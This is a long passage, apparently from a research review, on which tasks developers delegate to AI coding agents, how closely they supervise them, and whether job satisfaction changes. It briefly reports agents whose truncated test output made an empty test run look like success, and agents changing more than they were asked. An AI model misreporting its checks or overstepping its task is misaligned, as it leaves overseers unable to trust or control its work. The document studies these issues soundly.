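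Other outdated lines only waste effort, which makes them easy to overlook. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real examples over 732 runs. In one, the file's test command pointed to a folder that had since moved. The command found no tests, but the way agents had shortened its output made the failure look like success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair therefore tested nothing. That model needed about two extra steps per run, a third more than with a correct line. The researchers detected no extra effort in the other two examples.

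The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none of them corrected the instruction file. Mehtiyev and colleagues compare this to debt, because one edit would remove the error, but until someone makes it, every later session that uses the line has extra work. This is the original problem of documentation again, since an agent that works around an error leaves it for whoever comes next.

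### What is worth writing down

The value of the extra text depends on who reads it and what they would have without it. A newcomer to a project with no README may be grateful for one that only describes the folders, and a reviewer may be grateful for any description on a pull request that would otherwise have none. Few people would have written such text by hand.

Long documentation becomes a problem when readers have to search it for the part that matters. At the typical lengths Horikawa and colleagues found, someone reading the messages for forty commits would read about 2,900 words from Claude Code, compared with 400 from people. If the extra words explain why each change happened, they could save an hour of searching. If they restate the code, they make it harder to find the few messages that do give a reason. Researchers have mostly measured acceptance and response times, which don't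 show whether readers understood the change any better.

AI also weakens the case for storing descriptions of what code does. Anyone who wants to know how `discount` works can ask an AI assistant, which will read the current version and can't be misled by an outdated docstring if it works from the code alone. But once people forget the reason for a decision, no model can recover it from the code. Ana can save the reason with little effort by giving it to the agent with the task and asking the agent to record it in the commit message. One sentence is often enough, such as "The payment company now sends discounts as fractions."

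Some of Microsoft's developers wanted a tool that would do this for whole projects. It would collect tickets, notes and past changes, and answer questions such as "why was this done?" with links to the original records. One of them found it "very easy for crucial design decisions and context to get lost" between a conversation and the document written about it later. They also wanted the tool to point out gaps in the record instead of inventing reasons to fill them.

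## How much do developers really hand over?

Developers now hand over much of their work to AI, including a lot of the coding that many once wanted to keep. Most still expect to approve what AI produces, but many approve some of it without looking closely. Tests and documentation are no longer the most common uses of AI, but developers still give agents the most freedom on those tasks.

### Coding has overtaken testing

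The largest recent survey is Stack Overflow's, which drew 30,903 responses in 2026. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by Ardan Labs, a company that trains and advises software teams, lists the share of respondents who use AI for each kind of work.

| Use of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Generating code in familiar areas | 69.3% |
| Debugging, troubleshooting or refactoring | 63.8% |
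| Answering straightforward technical questions | 59.4% |
| Writing or improving tests | 58.1% |
| Understanding a new codebase | 49.7% |

The top two figures are two or three points higher than those in Stack Overflow's summary, perhaps because they cover a slightly different group of people.

In the 2024 JetBrains survey, generating tests (60.7%) came just ahead of generating new code (57.4%). In 2026, the share was about the same for tests but roughly 12 points higher for code. The two surveys had different samples and worded their options differently, so the size of the change is uncertain. But the increase fits JetBrains' mid-2026 finding that agents alone were producing almost half of professional developers' code.

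Ardan Labs doesn't include documentation among the five uses of AI it lists. The nearest is communication, for which only 35% of respondents rated AI useful or very useful, compared with 75% for implementation. Another 46% didn't use AI for communication and didn't plan to. That category probably covers messages to colleagues more than docstrings, so these figures are weak evidence of how often developers let AI write documentation.

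All these figures count people, so they don't show how much work each person hands over. Someone who asks for one test a month counts as much as someone whose agent writes fifty a day. AI has become a bigger part of the day, and Stack Overflow found that 80% of respondents used it for at least an hour. Agents account for some of the growth. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of people who use agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

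Daily use was higher among software architects (52%) and senior executives (50%) than among developers (40%). Stack Overflow thinks executives' backing is driving adoption. Some developers may therefore be handing work to agents because their employers want them to, and usage figures don't distinguish them from developers who do so gladly.

### What agents leave behind in public projects

Surveys depend on people's memory, but public repositories record the work itself, and many agents sign what they produce. Codex, for example, puts its changes on a branch (a separate line of work that can later join the main project) whose name starts with "codex/". Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduces AIDev, a dataset built using such signatures, which contains pull requests that agents wrote for 47,000 developers.

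In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) started from AIDev and collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. Agents had signed 9,428 of them, or about 4%. They grouped these by topic and found that developers mostly used agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks. Maintainers generally accepted narrow, clearly defined changes more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the project.

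That finding is consistent with the idea that developers hand over chores, but it doesn't show that tests and documentation make up most of what agents do. A chore can easily be a piece of coding, such as adding the same setting to twelve files.

The work is hard to sort by type because one pull request often contains several. If Ana asks an agent to add voucher codes to the shop, the result may include the new code, six tests and a paragraph in the README. Gao and Chen found that agents write a lot of documentation, and Milanese and colleagues found the same for tests. But human-written pull requests of the same size changed tests only somewhat less often than agents' did. If developers used agents mainly to hand off testing, the gap would probably be much wider.

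The 4% is also likely to be too low, because it leaves out developers who delete the signature or copy an agent's code into their own pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found only 219 pull requests by Claude Code and 6,057 by Codex. Yet 79% of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026 used Claude Code, more than any other agent. The surveyed developers differ from those in the repositories, and the two datasets are nearly a year apart, but missing signatures probably explain part of the mismatch.

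*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses internal records to follow the same developers at one company for 28 months. Most of them weren't using AI at the start. The company then mandated its use, and by the end AI tools were writing most of their code. Because of the mandate, we can't tell how many developers would have chosen to hand over that much.

### What developers said they would accept

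Developers who are willing to let AI write something may still want to approve it before the AI proceeds. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri and colleagues sorted 1,535 answers from the July 2025 survey of Microsoft developers by the highest level of AI autonomy each person would tolerate for a task.

The median answer was L3, where AI does the work but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. 74% of the answers were at L3 or below, 10% were at L4, where AI goes ahead unless the developer steps in, and 16% were at L5, where it works alone. L5 may be more common than L4 because people writing a few lines about what they want are unlikely to think to mention a veto.

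One developer at L3 wanted AI to generate code "in a way that makes it easy for me to follow along". Another, at L5, imagined a product manager stating what needed testing and AI doing the rest.

The researchers counted the roughly 8% of answers that fell between two levels at the lower one, so the true share above L3 could be a few points higher than 26%. They also left out 412 of the survey's 860 participants because they had written too little to classify. Those people may have had weaker opinions about AI than the other 448.

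How much autonomy people accepted depended on the kind of work. The table compares each kind with development, which includes coding, fixing bugs and refactoring.

| Kind of work | What it includes | Median level | Odds of accepting more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Coding, bug fixing, refactoring | L3 | 1 (the baseline) |
| Quality and risk | Testing, code review, security | L3 | 1.67 |
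| Infrastructure and operations | Environment setup, deployment, monitoring | L3 | 0.79 (could be chance) |
| Design and planning | System design, requirements, project planning | L2 | 0.42 |
| Meta-work | Documentation, mentoring, communication, learning | L2 | 0.33 |

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. Suppose Ana has a 25% chance of accepting more than L3 for a coding task, or odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.67 gives her a 36% chance for quality and risk work, and multiplying them by 0.33 gives her a 10% chance for meta-work.

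These ratios come from a statistical model that adjusts for who answered and how they felt about each task. The raw numbers don't show the same advantage for quality and risk work, where 26% of answers were above L3, the same as for all work. So the 1.67 ratio depends heavily on the adjustment.

Neither ratio fits the two tasks developers most want to hand over well. Documentation is part of meta-work, the group with the lowest odds, but developers accepted L3 for it. They were comfortable with AI organising what people already knew. Mentoring and delicate conversations with clients lowered the group's odds. Many people wanted no AI in these at all, and one wrote that "relationships are important."

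Choudhuri and colleagues group testing with code review and security. Developers accepted a lot of AI autonomy in generating tests and running security scans, but they wanted to approve code reviews and decide which tests to run. The researchers describe this as a distinction between toil and judgment.

The same person could also give different answers about how much to hand over. One participant used AI on products from the first idea to release, with hardly any supervision, but elsewhere in the survey wanted to keep "final judgment calls on ambiguous or high-stakes decisions".

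Even so, how much autonomy developers accept depends more on the person than on the task. Everything the researchers measured, including the type of work, how people felt about it and how experienced they were, explains about 7% of the variation. Adding consistent differences between people raises this to 49%. Wu and colleagues asked a different group about the agents they already used, and likewise found that differences between developers explained far more than differences between activities.

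Developers who had more experience with AI tools or were more comfortable with risk accepted more autonomy from AI. Neither years of software experience nor enthusiasm for new technology made a detectable difference.

### Letting AI act and letting it decide

Choudhuri and colleagues then looked separately at the action boundary (L2 to L3) and the decision-making boundary (L3 to L4). The table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary change when a developer rates a task one standard deviation higher. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

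| Developer's judgment of the task | Letting AI act | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Identity | 0.89 | 0.78* |
| Accountability | 0.82* | 0.91 |
| Demand | 0.97 | 1.20* |

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". If Ana is responsible for the shop's prices, she may welcome a list of cases to test but still want to write the tests herself, because writing them is how she makes sure they are right.

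Developers who identified with a task were less willing to let AI decide. They might accept AI-written code but still want to choose between designs or judge whether the result was good enough. Once AI goes ahead by default, developers are supervising work they used to think of as their own.

Demanding work had the opposite effect, since people with too much to do were more willing to stop approving everything the AI did. One developer who loved coding still accepted L5 for it because "there is simply too much work to do".

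Accountability and identity may each matter about equally at the action and decision-making boundaries, because each factor's confidence intervals overlap heavily. For accountability, the interval is 0.70 to 0.98 at the action boundary and 0.76 to 1.09 at the decision-making boundary. For identity, the intervals are 0.74 to 1.07 and 0.64 to 0.95, respectively. It is safer to conclude that both factors make developers more cautious, with only weak evidence of where each matters most.

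Still, the pattern helps explain why documentation is easy to hand over, since Microsoft's developers seldom identified with it and felt less accountable for it than for coding or testing. But most felt accountable for testing, even if they didn't identify with it. If accountability does hold people back from letting AI act, many developers who find tests tedious should still hesitate to let AI write them.

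### The conditions they set

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri and colleagues used the same survey to list 22 AI systems that developers wanted and the limits developers would put on each. Tests and documentation were prominent in both the systems and the limits.

Of the 155 developers who gave substantive answers about quality and risk, 44.5% wanted a system that would read a code change, work out what it affected and write the missing tests. They saw that the hard part was knowing what the change was supposed to do, so they wanted the system to ask when it couldn't tell. One said it should "ask for a lot of input before writing unit tests", especially for a new feature. They didn't want it to add tests to the project automatically or certify its own work, and they wanted evidence that it had run the tests it reported running.

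Documentation drew a similar response. Among 157 developers who wrote about meta-work, 45.9% wanted a system that would notice when a code change made a document out of date and suggest a correction. They wanted it to change only the affected passage, leave a gap where it lacked information, and treat everything as a draft until someone approved it. One developer was keen on automatically documenting what code does, but didn't think AI could fully explain the reasons behind it yet.

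Four conditions recurred across the 22 systems:

- The system should stay within the job it was given and stop when the job needs a judgment.
- It should show the sources behind its output.
- It should say when it lacks evidence or isn't confident.
- It should have access only to what it needs.

Developers were especially strict about infrastructure. They would let AI read logs and raise alarms, but not change a live system by itself.

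Choudhuri and colleagues call this pattern "bounded delegation". Developers wanted AI to do the assembly work around their craft, "never the craft itself". The paper argues that part of this boundary comes from the faults of current tools and may shift as they improve, but that better models are unlikely to shift the part that comes from developers' wish to own their decisions. As evidence, it notes that developers set limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly do.

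"Never" is too strong even for the survey, in which some respondents accepted L5 for development and one thought that AI should take it over in general. By mid-2026, agents were also writing much more of the code than this principle would suggest. Choudhuri and colleagues accept in a later analysis that how much autonomy people tolerate can change with experience and with newer models. Developers may still prefer to keep the decisions for themselves, even as more of the work comes to count as assembly.

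### Watching experienced developers at work

The Microsoft survey recorded what developers said they would accept, while Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched developers work with agents for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Between August and October 2025, they observed 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience, each working for 45 minutes on a task they chose, and interviewed them afterwards. They also surveyed 99 experienced developers whom they found through AI-related projects on GitHub.

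The 13 developers kept close control of their agents. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. In the median session, the developer gave the agent fewer than two steps per prompt. One developer's prompt listed several steps and ended by telling the agent to do only the first.

How the developers checked the agent's work depended on whether they knew the area. Nine were working within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three were doing something unfamiliar, and they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the resulting program but didn't necessarily read the code. (The last used the agent to explain a codebase while he changed it himself.) The developers therefore checked the code least closely where mistakes would have been hardest for them to spot. That makes sense, because reading unfamiliar code takes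 longer, but it also means that a developer can hand over more authority just by working outside their own field.

The presence of two researchers probably made everyone a little more careful. The survey is less prone to that problem, but its respondents were likely to be enthusiasts, and only 6% of the people invited replied. Huang and colleagues counted how many respondents described each task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

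| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Tedious or repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Boilerplate and scaffolding | 25 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Code review | 7 | 4 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

Documentation and tests are among the safest tasks on the list to hand to AI, and nobody thought agents could replace human judgment. The counts show how many people happened to mention each task, so the 79 who didn't mention documentation didn't necessarily disagree with the 20 who did.

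One respondent praised agents as "surprisingly good at writing general tests for already existing code", but tests written for existing code are also the most likely to repeat its faults.

Respondents also considered agents poor at complex tasks, by 16 mentions to 3. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the count would probably be different today. The objection to letting agents make decisions has less to do with the agents' skill. One developer used agents for everything but would "never let the agent be completely autonomous".

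### Approval without a close look

In Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, half of the 203 respondents used agents every day. These developers rated how independently their agents worked on eleven activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The ratings don't correspond to L1–L5, because trial participants found a five-level scale of that sort hard to interpret.

In 2026, developers gave agents the most freedom on testing and documentation, the same tasks they had been most willing to delegate in 2024. For testing, 53% gave their agents high autonomy, a rating of 4 or 5, and 51% did so for documentation, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. The differences between tasks are modest, though. At the ends of the scale, 12% supervised agents closely even on tests, and 13% let them plan independently.

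Agent users still kept some work for themselves, mostly to save time or to learn from it, and most had safeguards for the rest. For example, 63% required a warning or their own approval before an agent did anything risky. In principle, that keeps them at L3. But 64% admitted that they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The most common type was letting the agent use the internet or outside tools (36%), and the least common was letting it read passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

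Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action with little or no checking, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. If Ana's agent asks to run a command, she may click "yes" and then spend ten minutes reading the test the agent wrote. Her review won't catch an action that leaves no trace in the code, such as deleting a database.

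Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents and also have more requests to approve.

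Approving requests without much thought isn't always careless, since many are harmless. Agents also ask so often that people may stop paying attention. Developers who gave agents more autonomy on documentation were no laxer about approving any type of action, while those who gave them more autonomy on planning, architecture or security were laxer about every type. Handing over documentation therefore doesn't seem to mean that someone has stopped paying attention.

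Some 69% agreed that reviewing code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Approval is still required, but half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

In the survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent and interrupt it instead of approving each step. Wu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), which is based on records from millions of Claude Code sessions. It found that experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted more often. The company's data records what people did, so it doesn't share the weaknesses of a survey. It suggests that people who give agents more freedom may still be supervising them, in a different way.

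Developers usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only about a third had intervened because it was about to run a dangerous command or change a file it shouldn't touch. So developers mostly watch for the agent failing to do what they meant, which is also the main weakness of AI-written tests.

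Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to grant agents more autonomy. Two-thirds of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, but 59% asked for something that better models alone won't provide, such as clear limits on what an agent can touch, a record of what it did, or an easy way to undo it. One respondent wanted to know that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". Deleting a bad test or restoring an old documentation page is already simple, which may be part of the reason agents get more freedom with tests and documentation.

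All of this is self-reported. The researchers also threw out 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents finished suspiciously fast, so they probably removed some honest answers and may have kept some fake ones.

### Do people get careless once agents arrive?

If handing over tests and documentation made developers careless about them, their own work should get worse after agents join a project. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) checks for this by tracking 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived.

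Habits might have been changing everywhere, with or without agents, so Awan added 228 developers from repositories with no agent activity and used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If review comments became 30% shorter in both groups, the estimated effect of the agents would be zero. The whole 30% would count as an effect of the agents if comments became shorter only in the projects that had them.

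The clearest effect was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer once agents were in use. Testing improved slightly on all three of Awan's measures, and developers did the same amount of coding. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but this also happened among the 228 developers in projects without agents. Awan concludes that the decline in reviewing reflects a wider trend, and that no evidence shows developers making less effort because of agents.

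This suggests, reassuringly, that developers haven't stopped bothering with testing. The longer descriptions are harder to interpret, because AI may have written many of them and a description can be long without explaining much. They don't necessarily mean that developers are taking more trouble over documentation.

The comparison group has a weakness too. Developers in a repository with no visible agent activity may still use AI privately, in a chat window or with an agent that leaves no signature. If they do, AI could have contributed to the decline in reviewing in both groups, and the method would treat AI's contribution as part of the general trend. Awan's result rules out a large effect that appears only where agents openly submit work, but it can't show that reviewers would have become more lenient if nobody had been using AI.

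## Does handing over disliked tasks make developers more satisfied?

Most developers are glad to hand over writing tests and documentation, and they like the tools that do it. There is less evidence that their jobs as a whole become more satisfying. They will probably enjoy their work more if they spend the time they save writing code, but may not if they spend it checking AI output.

### The week they have and the week they want

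The most detailed figures on tasks and satisfaction come from a survey that Kumar and colleagues ran at Microsoft in mid-2024. They invited 6,000 developers in India and the United States, and only 8% completed it. Each developer described an ideal week, reported the hours they had spent on the sixteen activities over the last five working days, and rated those days for productivity and satisfaction on five-point scales.

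Developers typically spent about 12% of their actual week on communication and meetings, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on code review. In an ideal week, they would spend about 20% on coding and 15% on design, making room mainly by cutting meetings, task management, customer support, security and compliance work, and debugging.

Developers who were more satisfied with their week spent their time in ways closer to their ideal. Kumar and colleagues ranked activities by how much time each developer spent on them and by how much they ideally would, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. The median correlation was 0.59 among developers who were very satisfied with their week and 0.10 among those who were very dissatisfied. The share of time spent on each activity differed from the ideal by an average of 4.7 percentage points for the very satisfied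 and 10.4 for the very dissatisfied. The pattern for productivity was similar but weaker.

This could mean that people are happier when they can hand off work they don't want. But unhappiness could also shape the answers, since someone who has just had a miserable week may describe an ideal week that looks nothing like it.

### The puzzle of documentation

To see which activities mattered, Kumar and colleagues regressed satisfaction on the gap between actual and ideal time for each of sixteen activities. A positive number in the table means people who spent more time on the activity than they wished tended to be more satisfied. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no link existed.

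| Activity | Link with satisfaction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | +0.0161 | 0.005 |
| Refactoring | +0.0128 | 0.010 |
| Learning new technologies | +0.0126 | 0.023 |
| Coding | +0.0043 | 0.057 |
| Testing | +0.0031 | 0.494 |
| Security and compliance | −0.0090 | 0.001 |
| Communication and meetings | −0.0129 | 0.002 |
| Code review | −0.0133 | 0.038 |
| Environment setup | −0.0151 | 0.004 |

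Of the sixteen activities, documentation has the largest positive link with satisfaction, yet it was also the task developers most often said they would like to automate. Testing, another popular candidate for automation, has no clear link with satisfaction. Too much code review is linked to lower satisfaction, which matters because AI produces a lot of work for people to review.

The effects are small. Someone who spent ten percentage points more of the week on documentation than they wanted (four hours out of 40) would be about 0.16 points more satisfied on a five-point scale. The numbers are also meaningful only relative to each other, because a week always adds up to 100% and extra time on one activity must come from the others. The sixteen published numbers add up to zero, so a value near zero, like the one for testing, means only that the activity is about average.

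If the regression described cause and effect, moving four surplus hours from testing to coding would raise satisfaction by only about 0.01 points, and moving them from documentation to code review would lower it by about 0.29 points. These results give little support to the idea that swapping testing and documentation for coding makes developers happier.

One possible explanation for the documentation result is that developers who asked for automated documentation often wanted to have documents rather than to stop writing them. The category included help with understanding existing systems, and one respondent complained of the time lost working out how parts of the code depended on each other. In their ideal week, developers would spend somewhat more time on documentation than they did.

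Another possible explanation is that developers write more documentation in weeks that are already going well. Microsoft was in the middle of a security push when the survey went out, and a developer with a few hours to write a guide probably wasn't rushing to meet a security deadline. One respondent said documentation was left to volunteers because it wasn't rewarded, and volunteers may enjoy it more than most developers do.

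The result could also be a fluke, since with sixteen activities to test, about one should pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A common correction lowers the threshold to about 0.003, which only security and communication meet. Also, when Kumar and colleagues compared total hours, developers who felt both productive and satisfied spent less time on documentation than others. This makes the positive link less convincing, though it isn't strictly a contradiction, because someone can write little documentation and still write more than they wanted to.

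### What one survey can't show

Kumar and colleagues surveyed each developer once. A cross-sectional survey like this can show that satisfaction is correlated with how developers spend their time, but not which causes the other or whether something else causes both. For instance, a good manager might protect a team from needless meetings, give people time to write things down and make the job more pleasant in other ways.

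Kumar and colleagues found that 74.5% of developers who used AI tools daily were satisfied with their week, and that the share fell as people used the tools less often. They take this as a sign that AI improves satisfaction, but satisfied developers may have more energy to try new tools, or well-run teams may both keep developers satisfied and adopt the tools sooner.

Kumar and colleagues also looked at developers who felt productive but dissatisfied. This group spent the most time on code review, monitoring, communication and mentoring, and the researchers suggest automating these tasks. Automating mentoring conflicts with what developers wanted, since they would spend more time on it in an ideal week. Developers in Microsoft's 2025 survey of its own staff also preferred to keep mentoring for themselves.

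### Satisfaction as a mix of tasks

A simple model helps to explain why losing a disliked task might not help. Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, assume that workers care about their income, their leisure and how fulfilling their tasks are. In Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, fulfilment is the sum over all tasks of how meaningful a task is multiplied by the time the worker spends on it:

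M = ω₁ℓ₁ + ω₂ℓ₂ + … + ωₙℓₙ

Here ω is the meaningfulness of a task and ℓ is the time spent on it. Dividing M by total working hours gives the average fulfilment per hour worked.

Suppose Ana works 40 hours a week and rates her satisfaction with each kind of work out of 5. She spends 10 hours on tests and documents, which she rates 2, 10 hours on coding, which she rates 5, 5 hours on code review, which she rates 2, and 15 hours on everything else, which she rates 3. Her average rating, weighted by hours, is (10 × 2 + 10 × 5 + 5 × 2 + 15 × 3) ÷ 40 = 3.125. The table shows what could happen after she starts using AI.

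| Ana's week | Tests and documents (2) | Coding (5) | Review (2) | Other (3) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | 15 hours | 3.125 |
| AI frees 6 hours, which go to coding | 4 | 16 | 5 | 15 | 3.575 |
| AI frees 6 hours, which go to review | 4 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 3.125 |
| AI also takes 6 hours of coding, and all 12 go to review | 4 | 4 | 17 | 15 | 2.675 |

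Each hour Ana moves from one task to another changes her average by the difference between the two ratings, divided by 40. Moving an hour from tests to coding raises her average by 3/40 of a point, moving one from tests to review leaves it unchanged, and moving one from coding to review lowers it by 3/40. The effect of handing over tests therefore depends on how she rates the work that replaces them, as well as on how much she dislikes writing them.

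She could also take the six hours off. Her remaining 34 hours would average about 3.32, a little better than before, and she would have more rest, which Suh and Oh's model counts separately.

The ratings won't stay fixed in real life. Ana may find the eleventh hour of review much worse than the first, or enjoy coding less if she no longer tests the code herself. But the example shows what to look for in the evidence: how many hours AI frees, what developers do with them, and how they feel about the new work.

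### How much time is there to move?

Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers in all kinds of jobs in South Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20%.

Workers who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output. Satisfaction rose by 0.039 on a scale from −5 to +5 for each percentage point of time saved, so the average saving would add about 0.15, a small gain. Workers estimated both the time AI saved and its effect on their satisfaction themselves, and someone who likes AI may overstate both.

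The time workers saved was almost uncorrelated with changes in their output (a correlation of 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took much of the saved time as breaks during the working day. The share of time workers spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Few of the respondents were developers, and most developers now have far more capable tools than these workers had.

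Software companies report bigger savings, though these seem to be shrinking. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 26% of developers said AI saved them ten or more hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI* (2026). About a quarter of developers therefore still believe they save at least as much time as Ana originally spent on tests and documents.

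The drop is surprising because the tools improved so much that year. Developers may be spending more time correcting what agents produce, or they may have got used to AI and forgotten how long things took without it. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people. Only 28% said they had noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output, so the person who saves time on a task may pass some of the work on to someone else.

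### Less coding, more supervision

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, found that most developers spent less time writing code. If AI took over only tests and documents, they would have more time for it. The study surveyed professional software engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Because 95 people took part both times, it can show how the same people's views changed, which a single survey cannot.

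In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when using AI, and 2% said they spent more. Participants attributed much of the saving to boilerplate and other small, repetitive pieces of code, which many developers are happy to give up. Of the six tasks in the survey, time spent coding fell the most. Time spent testing also fell, while time spent reviewing code rose slightly.

Between the two surveys, the balance shifted from creating code (designing, writing and refactoring) towards verifying it (reviewing, testing and debugging). The overall shift was statistically significant, but none of the six tasks individually changed significantly.

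Vella and Blincoe think the usual list of tasks leaves out much of the new work, which they call supervisory engineering work. It consists of telling AI what to do, judging what it produces, and correcting it. A developer who writes three prompts, rejects two answers and repairs the third may not consider any of that code review. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

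They then asked how AI affected three aspects of working life:

- Feedback loops: how quickly developers learn whether something works.
- Cognitive load: the mental effort that the work takes.
- Flow state: being able to concentrate without interruption.

The share who said AI made at least one of the three aspects worse rose from 14% to 27% over six months. Flow was the most common complaint in that group, cited by 54% at the start and 76% at the end. One participant spent less time "in the zone" because they switched to something else while AI produced code. None of those who complained at the start rated all three aspects as improved six months later.

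Even so, 84% of participants in each survey said AI had made them more productive, and nobody moved to a negative view. Average ratings for all three aspects were still better than neutral in April 2025. The rating for feedback loops improved significantly over the six months, while the declines in the ratings for flow and cognitive load were small enough that they could be due to chance. Among the 94 people who answered, the rise from 14% to 27% means about a dozen more had a complaint.

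These developers' hours seem closest to the last row of Ana's table, where AI takes some of the coding as well as the chores. But their ratings don't suggest that their work got worse by as much as hers did. Some of the code they gave up was probably dull, and not everyone would rate supervising AI as low as Ana rates review. Vella and Blincoe didn't ask how satisfying developers found supervising AI, and recommend that researchers find out.

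The study may also make AI look better than it is, because people who had given up on the tools weren't eligible. Of those who took part twice, 82% had changed their combination of tools in between, which complicates the comparison. The study also ended before agents became common, so the developers were handing over much less of their coding than many do now.

### Satisfied with the tools, less sure about the work

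People can be satisfied with AI tools without finding their jobs more satisfying. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, studied 22 developers at the business software company SAP over four days. On the first and last days, the developers did set tasks, mostly with GitHub Copilot. In between, they did their normal work and recorded each task.

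Before the sessions, the 22 participants rated statements about AI at work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). All of them agreed that AI was helpful for monotonous tasks (average 4.50). They also tended to agree that it made their work less strenuous (4.05) and that it supported them even in tasks they enjoyed (3.64). Sixteen were satisfied or very satisfied with the tools, and nobody was dissatisfied.

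Respondents' ratings of the statement that AI made them feel more fulfilled in their work averaged only 2.91, and ten people disagreed with it, more than with any other statement. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that the tools may be automating parts of the job that developers enjoy, such as hands-on coding, and leaving them with more checking. They didn't test this explanation. Disagreeing with the statement also doesn't mean that AI made someone less fulfilled, and developers can be satisfied with a tool without feeling more fulfilled.

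In the records of ordinary work, developers used AI in 55% of their development tasks and found it helpful in 88% of those. But they reported more mental effort on development tasks with AI than without it, and felt about equally productive either way. They may have saved AI for harder problems, which would explain the extra effort, but Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think this is unlikely because the developers mostly described using it for routine work.

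In the controlled sessions, Copilot reduced the workload when people used either the suggestions that appear as they type or the chat window, but not when they used both for the same task. The tasks were short programming exercises, whereas on a real project a developer also has to explain the context to the AI and check that its answer fits.

One developer said that taking part in the study had made them realise "how much I enjoy no longer writing my own comments and unit tests".

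### Less focus and less control

More recent evidence suggests that AI changes the experience of programming more than the tasks involved. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people to rate 26 statements twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. They collected the answers between June and September 2026, when many developers were using agents. The table shows some of the average ratings, where 5 means "strongly agree".

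| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I enter a state of deep focus | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I have control over the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I review other developers' pull requests | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| I write unit tests by hand | 3.40 | 3.48 |

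The first five differences are statistically significant, and the last two are small enough to be due to chance. When they used AI, respondents also lost track more often of what a piece of code was supposed to do.

Mali and colleagues suggest that people lose focus because they turn to other things while an agent works. In *Theory of Developer Momentum*, Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) suggest that developers lose control because AI lets them produce a lot of code without the understanding they used to gain by writing it. A developer who asks for a test suite and a new feature at once may have only the checking left to become absorbed in.

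The rating for writing unit tests by hand hardly changed, which doesn't fit the rest of the evidence well, since most developers in the 2024 JetBrains survey already used AI to generate tests. Mali and colleagues think people may be unwilling to give up control of their tests. But the instructions were vague about what a rating meant, so respondents may have rated how important testing was rather than how often they did it by hand.

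None of the 48 said they reviewed other people's pull requests more when using AI, and 18 said they did so less. That counts against the idea that everyone ends up like Ana, with 17 hours of review a week. However, the statement covered only colleagues' code, not the time developers spend checking code from their own agents.

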